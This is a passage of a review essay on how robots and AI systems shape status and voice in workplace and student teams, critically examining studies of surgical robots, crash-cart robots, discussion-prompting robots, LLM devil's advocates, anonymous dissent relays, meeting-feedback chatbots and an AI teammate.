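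The group had the same kind of software as its colleagues, so the difference in learning came from how people divided the work. However, the group's work was slower and included mistakes that were hard to catch. A surgeon who hands the controls to a trainee faces the same trade-off, and mistakes in surgery can injure a patient. It is therefore understandable that hospitals found it hard to give trainees more practice, but much less so that the pharmacies kept the assistants from clearing jams.

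### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent fieldwork still finds people taking on new roles around surgical robots. Anastasia Sergeeva, who led the da Vinci study, writes in *Robots en nuestra niebla* (2025) that accounts of robots in real workplaces differ radically from the popular image of ever more capable machines. Part of the difference is how much people do to keep the robots working.

*The Invisible Work of Robotic Surgery* (Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the Mako Product Specialist, who supports teams that use the Mako robot for joint surgery. The robot's vendor requires the role. Much of the coordination behind robotic surgery goes unseen. *The Choreography of Care* (Vermeulen, Dwyer and colleagues, 2026), a related ethnography of Mako operations, describes responsibility and timing as spread across the whole team, not just the surgeon and the robot.

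Like the pharmacy technicians, the specialist knows a machine that colleagues depend on. But the pharmacists saw and encouraged the technicians' new skills, whereas a specialist whose work goes unnoticed may have power without much status. The vendor's requirement probably also limits what nurses and technicians can gain, because someone else already has the job of looking after the robot. In the UK pharmacies, the hospital's own staff did this job, and one occupation gained standing as a result.

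Hospitals are also trying to give trainees more practice. Glasgow (2026), in *Residents Build Robotic Surgery Skills in Intensive Hands-On Course*, reports that 16 surgical residents at the University of Colorado took an annual course with dedicated console time. Four residents attended each eight-hour day and shared two robots that Intuitive provided. If one person operated each robot at a time, a resident could get up to four hours at the controls, as much as in 16 operations with 15 minutes at the controls in each.

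Scheduled time of this kind reaches residents who wouldn't have been given it by a senior surgeon, so it could narrow the gap between favoured trainees and the rest. However, Beane argues that trainees need to struggle, make mistakes and recover in real work rather than simulations, and a one-day course can offer little of that. The course also leaves the trainee's position in the operating room unchanged, because the surgeon can still finish the operation alone.

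## Robots meant to help junior and excluded members speak

A surgeon dismissed the staff who warned that a robotic tool was close to a patient's bladder. Many junior people never speak up, because they expect to lose the argument or to suffer for starting it. To help them, researchers have proposed robots that voice the objection themselves and robots that draw quiet people into the conversation.

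### A crash cart that stops the line

A crash cart is a wheeled cabinet of drugs and equipment that hospital staff use in emergencies such as cardiac arrest. For *Coordinating Clinical Teams* (2019), Taylor, Lee and colleagues spent three months working with nurses from five US hospitals on how robots could support them. The nurses imagined a robotic crash cart that would drive itself to the bedside, open the right drawers and guide the team through resuscitation step by step.

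They also wanted a robot that could "stop the line", that is, halt work when someone sees a danger to the patient. The phrase comes from car factories, where a worker who spots a fault can stop the assembly line. Nurses are well placed to stop the line because they work closely with patients, but senior colleagues often confront or penalise those who speak up, which discourages them from trying again. Hospitals introduced safety checklists partly to help, but a nurse still has to get the physician to follow them.

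When a physician contaminates the sterile field, the area around a procedure that staff keep free of germs, a nurse who notices has to correct someone with more training and authority in front of the team. Some nurses have proposed a robot that would detect the error and announce it. The physician would get the same information without a junior colleague having to contradict a senior one. A nurse who agreed could then back the robot up, which is probably easier than speaking first. The nurses saw the robot as a neutral third party.

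The robot's neutrality would depend on who decided what counts as an error, and on whether physicians believed that no nurse had triggered the warning. A physician could also ignore a robot, as the surgeon ignored his staff. Even a robot that worked well would make it easier to object without making physicians think more highly of nurses. If it caught most errors first, nurses would have fewer chances to show that they can catch them.

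Taylor and colleagues interviewed nurses and based their design advice on what the nurses said they wanted. They didn't test whether a robot that announces errors makes nurses speak up more or gets physicians to listen.

Later work has focused on helping staff find things in the cart. In *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!*, Taylor, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) built three remote-controlled prototypes and tested the second, which could drive around and open its own drawers, at a two-day training event for emergency staff. Four groups used it and nine used an ordinary cart. The groups with the robot reported a lower workload (56.8 against 64.0, p = 0.04) but rated its usability at 39.4 out of 100, which counts as unacceptable. Most people overlooked the drawers it opened. They couldn't push it out of the way, its sudden movements startled some of them, and one person yelled at it. The third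 prototype used drawer lights, speech and alerts instead.

One of Taylor and colleagues' design principles from this work is that a crash cart robot must not interrupt human autonomy and should help only when prompted. That is hard to reconcile with stopping the line, which interrupts a physician who hasn't asked for help. They suggest that a cart could speak up when it detects a risk, such as when someone takes the wrong item from a drawer. This would catch some mistakes, but not a physician skipping a safety protocol.

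Tests of the newer design measured workload and attitudes. In *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory experiment with 84 people, participants preferred a cart that spoke the drawer number and flashed its lights as a reminder to give medication. They rated it more useful than a cart that swapped the two signals or one that gave no help. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) tested the cart in simulated resuscitations with 115 participants. Spoken directions reduced the effort that people reported, but the study collected only 45 workload surveys. The *RFM-HRI* dataset (2026) records how 41 participants reacted when a robotic cart failed during a search.

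None of these studies measured whether nurses challenged physicians more often, but researchers could use the same equipment to study such challenges. In the simulated resuscitations, two physician assistants secretly controlled what the cart said. An actor playing a physician could make a planned mistake, and researchers could compare how often the team corrected it after a nurse pointed it out and after the cart did.

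### A robot that ignored the senior doctor

Komura, Ozaki and Yamada (2024), in *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy*, studied whether a robot could change who does the talking. They formed 10 groups, each with one experienced doctor (average age 40) and two students or junior doctors (average age 24). Each group held three 10-minute discussions about AI in medicine, such as how to share a computer's prognosis with a patient, and had to propose one solution in each.

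A child-like robot, 28 centimetres tall, sat on the table and used microphones to detect where speech was coming from. It turned towards whoever was speaking as a backchannel, a small sign of listening like a nod or "uh-huh". Once a minute, it turned to the person who had spoken least, opened its hands and said, "What do you think?"

Each group went through three conditions in random order. In one, the robot directed both actions at all three people. In another, it directed them only at the juniors and ignored the senior doctor. In the third, it stayed still. The researchers told participants that the robot was listening and might move, but not how it would choose whom to face.

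Participation inequality is how unevenly members share speaking time or turns. Komura and colleagues measured it by adding up how far each member was from the group's average:

Inequality = Σ |p_i − p̄|

p_i is the number of seconds that member i spoke, and p̄ is the average for the group. Suppose the senior speaks for 300 seconds and the juniors for 120 and 60. The average is 160, so the distances from it are 140, 40 and 100, and the index is 280. The senior would have to give up half of that, 140 seconds, for everyone to speak equally.

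The index has two limitations. If everyone in the example spoke for twice as long, it would double to 560 although the shares were the same. It also doesn't show who is dominating, because a group in which a junior spoke for 300 seconds and the senior for 60 would also score 280. Komura and colleagues therefore analysed the speaking times of seniors and juniors separately as well. These are the p-values:

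| Comparison | Senior's speaking time | Juniors' average speaking time |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference among the three conditions | 0.026 | 0.057 |
| Robot ignored the senior vs robot included everyone | 0.053 | 0.124 |
| Robot ignored the senior vs still robot | 0.089 | 0.476 |
| Robot included everyone vs still robot | 0.536 | 0.124 |

The robot's behaviour probably affected how long seniors spoke, since the overall test for them was significant. They tended to speak least when the robot ignored them, but no comparison between two conditions was significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value of 0.053 includes a correction for making three comparisons and would otherwise be about 0.018, so a real effect is plausible. With 10 groups, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

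The evidence that juniors benefited is weaker. Their speaking time did not differ detectably between when the robot encouraged only them and when it sat still (p = 0.476). Neither seniors nor juniors took a significantly different number of turns. Komura and colleagues report no test of whether the inequality index fell when the robot ignored the senior.

The paper's title therefore claims more than the data show. Komura and colleagues write in the abstract that they couldn't conclusively establish differences between the robot's behaviours. A 2026 thesis on robots in brainstorming nevertheless cites the experiment as showing that such a robot can reduce dominant speakers' talking time.

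Seniors were about equally satisfied in all three conditions (p = 0.716), which Komura and colleagues take as a sign that a robot could restrain them without annoying them. With only 10 people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that nothing changed. The researchers don't report the same comparison for juniors, whom the robot was supposed to help.

Even if the effect is real, people may not want to use it. Seniors took about as many turns, so they must have kept each one shorter. Komura and colleagues suggest that a speaker may feel unrecognised when the robot doesn't turn to face them. If so, the robot works by withholding a courtesy from one person, much like robots that raise someone's standing by favouring them. The experiment tested only people who didn't know the rule, and a senior doctor who knew it might talk as long as before or resent the robot.

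### When the robot does the welcoming

Robots might encourage people better with praise than with prompts. For *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* (2020), Sebo, Dong and colleagues studied 39 groups of three teenagers. As in their robot liaison experiment, an outsider joined two insiders to choose survival items with the talking robot Jibo.

In 10 groups, the robot Jibo only answered questions. In the other 29, it also offered hints, listening cues such as "yeah", and praise that included the person's name, such as "good idea Salim". Each person in those 29 groups received about the same amount of this support, including five or six remarks that used their name over half an hour.

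Outsiders spoke slightly more in the minute after Jibo praised them by name than in the minute after it praised someone else, while insiders spoke slightly less. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.047), and it was clearer when Sebo and colleagues compared praise by name with a general remark such as "okay" (p = 0.007).

The changes were tiny. Outsiders spoke for an extra 1.2% of the minute in the first comparison and 1.9% in the second, or about one second. Insiders spoke for about one second less after praise, which accounts for roughly half of the gap. Over the whole discussion, outsiders in groups with a supportive robot didn't speak significantly more than those in groups without one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that praising outsiders by name briefly gets them to speak more, but not the claim that it gives them a larger part in the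 conversation.

Meanwhile, the supportive robot changed how the insiders treated the outsider. Sebo and colleagues counted the seconds of verbal backchannels that each person received from human teammates:

| Recipient | Robot only answered questions | Robot also gave support |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 28.0 seconds | about 19.5 seconds |
| Insider | 14.9 seconds | 15.3 seconds |

The figure of 19.5 is calculated from the other averages in the paper. Without the robot's support, insiders spent nearly twice as long saying "yeah" and "mm hmm" to the newcomer as to each other. With it, the gap was much smaller (p = 0.045 for the change).

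Sebo and colleagues find it most plausible that insiders gave the outsider fewer backchannels because the robot was already welcoming the newcomer, so they felt less obliged to do it themselves. They also consider two other explanations. People might produce fewer backchannels when a robot adds its own, to avoid cluttering the conversation, but only the outsider received fewer. The insiders might also have come to see the robot and the outsider as a rival pair, but the robot supported everyone equally.

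The evidence for this effect isn't strong. Only 10 groups had a robot that gave no support, and the direct comparison between outsiders with and without its support was not significant. Outsiders also felt about equally included either way, so it is unclear whether they lost anything. Groups whose members gave each other more verbal backchannels reported more inclusion and more psychological safety (a shared belief that it is safe to take risks in front of the team). This is a correlation, though, and friendliness may explain both the backchannels and the higher ratings.

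The result still matters for the nurses' robot, because teammates who leave the welcoming to a machine might also leave the warnings to it. A nurse who would have mentioned a contaminated glove may wait for the cart to do so, and the cart may miss it. However, contradicting a physician may have serious consequences, unlike saying "yeah," so a nurse may rarely have spoken up even before the robot arrived. The risk of losing warnings is greatest in teams where nurses already speak up.

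### How much the robot's behaviour matters

Komura and colleagues built on an experiment with MicBot, the microphone-shaped robot that turned towards people. In that experiment, Tennent, Shen and Jung (2019) compared three versions of the robot in 36 groups of three. One version followed the conversation and encouraged quiet members, one moved at random and one stayed still. Members spread their backchannels (short responses such as "mm-hm") more evenly with the encouraging robot than with the still one, but not more evenly than with the one that moved at random. Groups that backchannelled more evenly also did better on the problem-solving task.

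The comparison with random movement makes the result harder to interpret, because movement alone may have produced it. A moving object on the table might make everyone more attentive, or give them something in common to react to.

A later experiment had a similar result with speech. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 51 groups of three played 30 rounds of a railway-building game with a humanoid robot. After each round, the robot made a vulnerable remark, a neutral remark about the task or no remark, depending on the group. People in groups with the vulnerable robot spoke for about twice as long, averaging 254 seconds each, compared with 124 with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one.

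Groups with the vulnerable robot didn't share speaking time more equally than groups with the neutral robot. Traeger and colleagues scored how far each person's share of the talk was from an equal third, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.14 with either talking robot and 0.25 with the silent one, which means a typical member's share was about 9 percentage points away from a third when the robot talked and about 17 points away when it didn't. The vulnerable remarks got people to talk more, while either kind of remark seems to have made their shares of the talk more equal.

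*The Hidden Influence of Robots* (Semerdzhiev, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, directly compared two manners of speaking. Twenty pairs of students spent 12 minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot, thinking of ways to improve campus life. Pepper used a small language model to generate its remarks. It joined in when someone addressed it, when the pair said they were stuck, after seven seconds of silence, or when the conversation was going in circles.

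Pepper was assertive with half the pairs, speaking quickly, challenging ideas and using phrases such as "You need to think about". With the other half, it was supportive, speaking slowly and softly and praising an idea before adding to it. Semerdzhiev measured how evenly partners spoke with an adjusted Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For two people, it is the difference between their word counts divided by their total, so partners who speak 600 and 400 words score 0.2. Unlike the index in the doctors' experiment, it doesn't rise just because people talk more.

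The robot's manner made no significant difference to the balance (p = 0.353), but pairs with the supportive robot had more exploratory talk, in which partners give reasons, question ideas and build on them (p = 0.023). Uncritical agreement and unreasoned disagreement didn't differ significantly. Semerdzhiev tested three kinds of talk, and the result for exploratory talk would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, so it needs repeating with more pairs.

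The interviews suggest that each robot's manner also had drawbacks. Some students said the assertive robot's steering reduced the variety of their ideas. Some people deferred to the supportive robot, including one who thought of it as "the expert in this field because he has all this information". A gentle manner may therefore give a robot more influence than a dominant one, though the interviews included too few people to establish this. It would fit earlier evidence that viewers trusted a dominant robot less.

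Semerdzhiev suggests that a robot can even out participation only if there is an imbalance to correct. Two students brainstorming about their own campus start out roughly equal, so neither version of the robot had much to change. The idea is sensible, but the robot's effect was still uncertain among the doctors and students, where there was a clear imbalance. A ranking based on years of medical training may be harder to change than accidental differences among strangers playing a game.

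The thesis also can't show how the robot's presence affected students, because every pair had a talking robot. With both versions, students said they paid less attention to their partner, spoke more formally and kept personal matters to themselves. If these effects are real, a robot that encourages a quiet person to speak could also make everyone more guarded.

### Equal speaking time and equal influence

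The experiments with these robots mostly measure how much people speak or how others respond while they are speaking. A junior member also needs colleagues to take their points seriously, and more speaking time doesn't guarantee that. In the pattern-judging experiments behind expectation states theory, both partners give exactly one opinion per round, yet the lower-ranked partner gives way more often. The formula that predicts how often each partner gives way doesn't include speaking time.

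Speaking time could still affect rank indirectly, because people who talk a lot early on tend to look competent. A robot that evened out speaking time in the first few minutes might prevent some of these impressions. This is more likely to work among strangers than among doctors and students, who already know which of them has the most training.

In emergencies, total speaking time is a poor guide to influence. If the quietest member of the group that spoke for 300, 120 and 60 seconds adds a five-second warning about a drug dose, the inequality index falls only from 280 to 277. But if the team acts on the warning, it may matter more than anything else in the conversation. If the robot instead got that person to talk for another two minutes about something unimportant, the index would fall much further without making the patient any safer.

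Equal speaking time isn't always best for a group, either. A senior doctor may know far more about the question than a student, and has less time to speak when the student speaks more. In the doctors' experiment, juniors were less satisfied with discussions in which speaking time was more equal, but only when the robot sat still (r = 0.67 between inequality and juniors' satisfaction, p = 0.032). Komura and colleagues suggest that starting to talk is stressful for juniors and that the robot's prompts relieved some of the pressure. One participant wrote that the prompts made it easier to break a silence. The correlation may be due to chance, since it comes from 10 groups and is one of several they calculated, but juniors may well find it a burden to fill a third of the time without help.

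Komura and colleagues cite research by Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) suggesting that groups perform better when members share the conversation more evenly, and the MicBot experiment found a similar link for backchannels. Neither finding shows that a robot would improve decisions by forcing members to speak for equal amounts of time. Members' respect for one another's judgement may explain both the even conversation and the better performance, in which case equal speaking time would not replace that respect.

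A more direct test would track whose ideas the group adopts. Each group of doctors and students had to propose one solution, so coders could have recorded who first suggested it and whether juniors' suggestions were adopted more often when the robot encouraged them. The robot liaison analysis used a similar measure, the number of each side's preferred objects that reached the final list. Sebo and colleagues could have tested the robot's praise this way, but their analysis of it covers only talk, backchannels and ratings.

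For the nurses' robotic cart, the equivalent measure is whether physicians change course after a warning, and whether that depends on who or what gives it. If physicians correct a mistake when the cart announces it but not when a nurse does, patients would be safer, but nurses would learn that their word counts for less than the cart's. If physicians start to listen to nurses because the cart has repeatedly confirmed their warnings, the cart would also have improved the nurses' standing.

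The robots in these discussions also gave juniors little help with what to say. Asking "What do you think?" helps someone who has an objection ready and is waiting for an opening more than someone who has a vague doubt and can't yet defend it against an expert. AI systems that supply arguments try to help people in the second situation.

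## Language models that argue for outnumbered members

A language model can write out an objection for a junior member who has only a vague doubt. This builds on the old practice of appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the majority when a group agrees too quickly. People in this role often don't believe their own arguments, and colleagues may hold the disagreement against them, a risk software doesn't face because it has no reputation in the team to protect.

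In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model play devil's advocate. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2024), a work in progress, explored a similar use in design teams. Soohwan Lee and colleagues at UNIST, a South Korean university, then turned to groups in which rank keeps people quiet. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a member who disagreed with the majority could write privately to an AI, which would restate the view as its own. They expected this to make dissenters feel safer but didn't test whether it did.

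*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reported the first experiment, which had no private channel. An AI posted its own counterarguments in 12 groups, and members were more satisfied with their decisions when it did. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reported on 24 groups, 12 of which had the private channel. Both papers report the same averages for the counterargument groups, so the later experiment appears to include the earlier one rather than replicate it.

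### Three seniors and one junior

The 96 participants, all Korean adults, worked in groups of four in an anonymous online chat. Three members of each group were randomly assigned to be "seniors" and one to be a "junior", and each person's role appeared beside their messages. Seniors expected 20,000 won (about $14). Juniors expected 15,000, plus 5,000 if the seniors approved of their teamwork and contributions. This gave the seniors legitimate power through their role and reward power through the bonus, although everyone received 20,000 won in the end.

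Each group spent 20 minutes choosing an employee to promote and another 20 choosing a contractor. The seniors read that they had to protect the company's stability, and the junior read that they needed to prove themselves with bold results. As a result, juniors rated the ambitious option higher than seniors did, at 5.96 versus 4.01 out of 7 in the promotion task and 5.00 versus 2.78 in the contractor task.

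Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the AI posted after about every eight human messages. It summarised the majority's view, agreed with part of it and asked a question that invited people to reconsider. In the other 12 groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, without the seniors knowing. The AI reworded these messages and posted them among its own counterarguments. With an ordinary anonymous suggestion box, the seniors would have known that someone disagreed and could easily have guessed that it was the group's only junior.

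After each decision, participants rated their experience on seven-point scales. The measure of psychological safety was a single statement, "I feel comfortable expressing my opinions in this group." The 2026 paper compares each version of the AI with all 24 juniors' ratings without it. The 2025 paper gives the ratings without AI for the counterargument groups alone, so subtraction yields the figures for the relay groups:

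| Juniors' average rating (1–7) | Counterargument groups, without AI | Counterargument groups, with AI | Relay groups, without AI | Relay groups, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort expressing opinions | 3.67 | 4.08 | 4.83 | 3.17 |
| The decision process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 4.28 | 3.45 |
| The outcome | 4.08 | 4.96 | 3.79 | 3.38 |

With counterarguments alone, juniors were more satisfied with the process (p = 0.003) and the outcome (p = 0.001), but their comfort in speaking up didn't change significantly. With the relay, their comfort fell by 1.67 points. They also agreed more strongly that they had felt marginalised, rating this 4.42 out of 7, compared with 3.46 for juniors without AI and 2.92 for those with counterarguments alone. Seniors' ratings changed little in either version.

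Each version had only 12 juniors. The statistical model assumes that juniors' and seniors' ratings vary equally, but juniors' ratings varied about twice as much, so the p-values for juniors are probably too small. The fall in comfort is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues write that the relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence for this is weak. Juniors sent about 15 messages with or without it. They typed 709 characters on average with the relay and 578 without AI, a difference that wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Seniors in the relay groups typed more too, so the juniors' share of the text rose only from 26% to 28%.

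Neither version gave juniors much more power over the decision. Groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time across all conditions. Juniors with counterarguments were happier than juniors without AI, mainly with decisions that went against them, but they didn't rate their own influence significantly higher.

### Being heard and gaining influence

Without AI, juniors typed slightly more than their equal share of 25%, yet they rated their influence on the outcome at 3.54, while seniors rated theirs at 5.58. With the relay, the juniors' rating fell to 2.42.

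A junior gains influence only if the seniors take an argument seriously and connect it with the person who made it. The relay made both less likely. The chat labelled all AI messages as coming from an AI, and seniors discounted them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. The junior lost nothing when seniors ignored one of the AI's own counterarguments, but when they ignored a relayed message, the junior watched the group dismiss their view and couldn't defend it as their own without giving up the anonymity. One junior had expected the AI to win more recognition for their opinion and felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't.

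If the seniors had accepted the argument, they would have credited the AI. Under expectation states theory, the junior would then have gained no standing, because the seniors would have had no reason to expect more of the junior. The junior also stood to lose money, since the seniors were to base the bonus partly on contributions and couldn't see any that went through the AI. The channel could therefore marginalise the junior in the way Lee and colleagues had designed it to prevent.

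Loss of ownership may explain only part of the decline. Juniors with the relay had to follow the discussion, decide what to say openly and what to send privately, and wait for the AI's next turn. They rated time pressure at 4.92, compared with 3.92 for juniors without AI. One complained that the AI had restated an idea too formally. Another wondered who would be responsible if a relayed argument changed the decision. A version that posted messages immediately and in the junior's own words might have done less harm.

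Lee and colleagues suggest letting senders preview, edit and time each message, and requiring the group to respond to counterarguments before it votes. These changes would help the group consider the argument, but the sender would still get no credit. A system could also let senders claim their ideas after the group accepts them, though nobody in this line of work has tested that. Where open dissent brings severe punishment, a junior member may reasonably prefer anonymity to credit. *Voice for the Voiceless*, an earlier manuscript of the 2026 paper, describes the choice as a trade-off between anonymity and recognition.

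### When the group has no ranks

AI interventions can improve decisions in groups of equals. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some facts that the others lacked, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew. In two thirds of the groups, an AI that didn't know the candidates' ratings summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate.

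All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the AI and 32.6% of groups without it (p = 0.022 for each of the two versions). Members' word counts were similarly unequal in every condition, so the groups with the AI decided better without sharing the conversation more evenly. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the devil's advocate, because every group with an AI could receive all the interventions.

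The task probably made persuasion easier than it was for Lee and colleagues' juniors. All three members earned a bonus for agreeing on the right candidate, and a person who revealed a candidate's exceptional rating gave the others a reason that didn't depend on who said it. The juniors had a preference, and the seniors' instructions gave the seniors grounds to reject it. An AI might therefore help an outnumbered member most by bringing out facts that colleagues can check. This needs testing in a group with ranks, since seniors might still doubt a fact because a junior supplied it.

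In half of the groups that had an AI, it wrote to each member privately, and in the other half it wrote to the whole group. Groups made the same number of correct decisions with either version, but people rated the shared AI more highly. Some people with the private version disliked that it told each member something different. Senior members might object more strongly if they discovered that an AI was secretly communicating with their junior.

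### Feedback before the next meeting

Helping junior members argue does not change how senior members behave. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people run meetings by using a "virtual co-host", which they tested with 68 people in 12 groups. Participants liked telling it their frustrations, but telling people they were talking too much had little or no effect.

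Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, then built a chatbot called Emily. After a meeting, Emily asked each person privately for feedback, such as whether everyone had been able to contribute. If the person approved, Emily passed the feedback to a colleague or the whole group without naming the sender. It presented the feedback as its own, much as the relay did.

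Before the next meeting, Emily used the induced hypocrisy procedure, in which people endorse a norm and then recall a time when they broke it. The discomfort is supposed to push them to change. Someone might set a goal of leaving room for others and then describe a meeting when they talked over a colleague. The goal stayed on that person's screen throughout the meeting. Emily also added its own suggestion about letting everyone participate, in case colleagues had sent no feedback. Recipients had to respond to the message before they could continue the discussion, unlike the seniors in the relay groups.

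Houtti and colleagues tested Emily in a laboratory with groups who already knew each other, and then at a consulting firm with about 60 employees in New York and Delhi. In both settings, people first held a meeting without the goal-setting conversation and later one with it:

| | Laboratory | Consulting firm |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 28, in 7 groups | 10 |
| People who gave feedback | 20 | 4 |
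| Median reported influence of the AI on own participation (0–1) | 0.13, then 0.75 | 0.50, then 0.63 |
| p-value for that change | < 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Measures of meeting quality that improved significantly | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In the laboratory, one person reported trying to let others speak more, and another set a goal to contribute and thought they had met it. According to the abstract, the agent made speaking times more balanced. The difference was in that direction but was not statistically significant in either test (p = 0.11 and p = 0.15), and a study of seven groups could reliably detect only a large effect.

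A further weakness is that the meeting with goal-setting always came second, so people may have rated it better because they had warmed up. Houtti and colleagues alternated the two group tasks and recruited people who knew each other, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Participants who have just promised a chatbot to behave differently may also be inclined to report that they did.

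At the firm, only one of the ten people gave substantive criticism, and three gave only praise. Employees rushed through the conversations between back-to-back meetings and found the questions about inclusion out of place in a routine check-in. Most of the meetings also had only two people, so the recipient knew who must have sent the feedback even though Emily withheld the sender's name. The field study therefore barely tested whether anonymity helps people criticise a superior.

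Employees at the firm mainly used Emily for private reflection. One, who supervised a less experienced consultant, had felt frustrated with their meetings for months. When the supervisor tried to hurry through the conversation with Emily, it pressed for a better answer. The supervisor realised they had assumed too much knowledge on the consultant's part and set a goal of going back to basics. This probably helped the consultant more than a few more minutes of speaking time would have, and the consultant didn't have to complain. The story is one person's account, and nobody measured whether the change lasted.

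### Who controls the feedback

Employees who had to criticise people above them saw more use in Emily than their supervisors did. One employee thought an AI intermediary would protect relationships because "there will be no confrontation". A supervisor saw confrontation as part of the job, since consultants have to learn to give difficult feedback to clients. Another wanted to filter feedback by asking, "do I care about this feedback or not?" Seeing who sent the feedback lets a manager reasonably give more weight to someone who knows the work well, but it also lets the manager dismiss a complaint because a junior made it, which anonymity is supposed to prevent.

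Managers also tend to decide whether a company buys such a system and how it is set up. Houtti and colleagues suggest that managers, executives and human resources staff could supply guidelines on the company's feedback culture, and that an agent could help junior employees phrase criticism of a manager in a suitably deferential way. This might make managers more willing to listen, but it might also soften a complaint so much that they miss it.

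Control over the norms is especially important in the induced hypocrisy procedure, because whoever chooses the norm decides who feels at fault. Houtti and colleagues warn that the procedure could push people towards one style of communication and penalise those who contribute by listening. If a manager valued short meetings above all, the agent could ask everyone to commit to brevity, and a junior member who asked an awkward question would then feel like a hypocrite. Even a goal of equal participation can lead a quiet member to promise to speak more, and so to take responsibility for a problem that a domineering colleague may have caused.

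Privacy also depends on whoever runs the system. In the study, only the recipient could see the feedback and goals addressed to them, but the system also recorded attendance, speaking times and people's private comments about their colleagues. An employer running its own version could keep or read these records, and employees who suspected this would have good reason to send only praise.

*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) argues that the organisations that most need these tools may be the least likely to adopt them, or may use them in ways that serve the majority. The AI that posted counterarguments shows how a tool could serve the majority without bad intentions. It made juniors more satisfied, but seniors still got their way in about four decisions out of five. A company that judged the tool by staff surveys would consider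 it a success. A better test would be how often teams adopted juniors' proposals and credited the juniors for them.

Giving juniors a say in the agent's settings might also help, as it might have helped the assistants in the UK pharmacies.

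## A chatbot as a teammate and the standing of the people around it

The AI systems that Lee and Houtti tested acted on someone's behalf, for example by voicing a junior member's objection. A chatbot can also join a team as an ordinary member that offers opinions and replies to others. Such a chatbot can change people's standing even if nobody designed it to, because it takes up part of the conversation in which people show what they know and win each other's respect.

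### Two students and Clever Lamarr

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared 16 teams of two undergraduates and an AI with 17 teams of three undergraduates. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026), by the teamwork consultant Graffius, describes the study's design and weaknesses. Each team had 18 minutes in a text chat to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue, with new information arriving partway through. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and had a fixed persona as a peer called "Clever Lamarr". It could write at most 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, per message. Full teams would total 83 students, but Graffius counts 80, so a few are probably missing from the data.

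The researchers analysed the chats with Group Communication Analysis, a method that Nia Dowell and colleagues introduced in *Group Communication Analysis* (2018) and tested on online group conversations with 2,429 participants. Software represents the meaning of each message as a vector, as in the Kimi experiment, and measures how similar it is to the messages that came shortly before. Let s(a, b) be the average similarity between what person a writes and what person b has just written. In a group of k members,

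Responsivity of a = Σ s(a, b) / (k − 1)

Social impact of a = Σ s(b, a) / (k − 1)

where each sum runs over every other member b. Responsivity is how far a person takes up what others said. Social impact is how far others take up what that person said.

Suppose Mia and Tom work with an AI. Mia's messages have a similarity of 0.10 to Tom's and 0.20 to the AI's, so her responsivity, the average of the two, is 0.15. Tom barely takes up her points (0.05), but the AI keeps restating them (0.25), so her social impact also averages 0.15. The AI's paraphrasing makes Mia look fairly influential even though Tom mostly ignores her. To learn about standing among people, researchers have to look at Mia and Tom alone. Between two people, however, Tom's responsivity to Mia equals Mia's impact on Tom, so a drop in both measures is a single finding.

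The method also mismeasures influence in some cases. A student who replies "ok, let's do that" has deferred completely but scores close to zero, while a student who repeats a teammate's point to reject it scores high.

### What happened between the students

The AI talked more than anyone else. Its messages were the most similar to one another, added the least new information and carried the least meaning per word. Students who worked with it responded less to one another than students in all-human teams, and reported less belonging and lower status. Students felt less valued the more the AI dominated the conversation. These differences appeared early in the session.

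The researchers didn't vary how much the AI talked, so the link between its dominance and feeling undervalued is only a correlation. Two students who had little to say to each other would have given Clever Lamarr a larger share of the conversation, and they might have felt undervalued even if it had talked less.

Another problem, Graffius notes, is that teams with the AI had two people and the others had three. A student with one human teammate has fewer people to respond to and perhaps less of a group to belong to, whatever the AI does. Adding teams of two people without AI would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of team size. The teams with AI included only three men, so the researchers could check some results only among women. The study also had no strong measure of how good the teams' decisions were.

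Because the study tested only one AI persona, it can't show whether the problems came from the teammate being an AI or from its talking a lot and saying little. A person who behaved that way would probably also make others feel less valued. Graffius seems right to conclude that the study is evidence about talkative, repetitive AI teammates in new teams without a leader.

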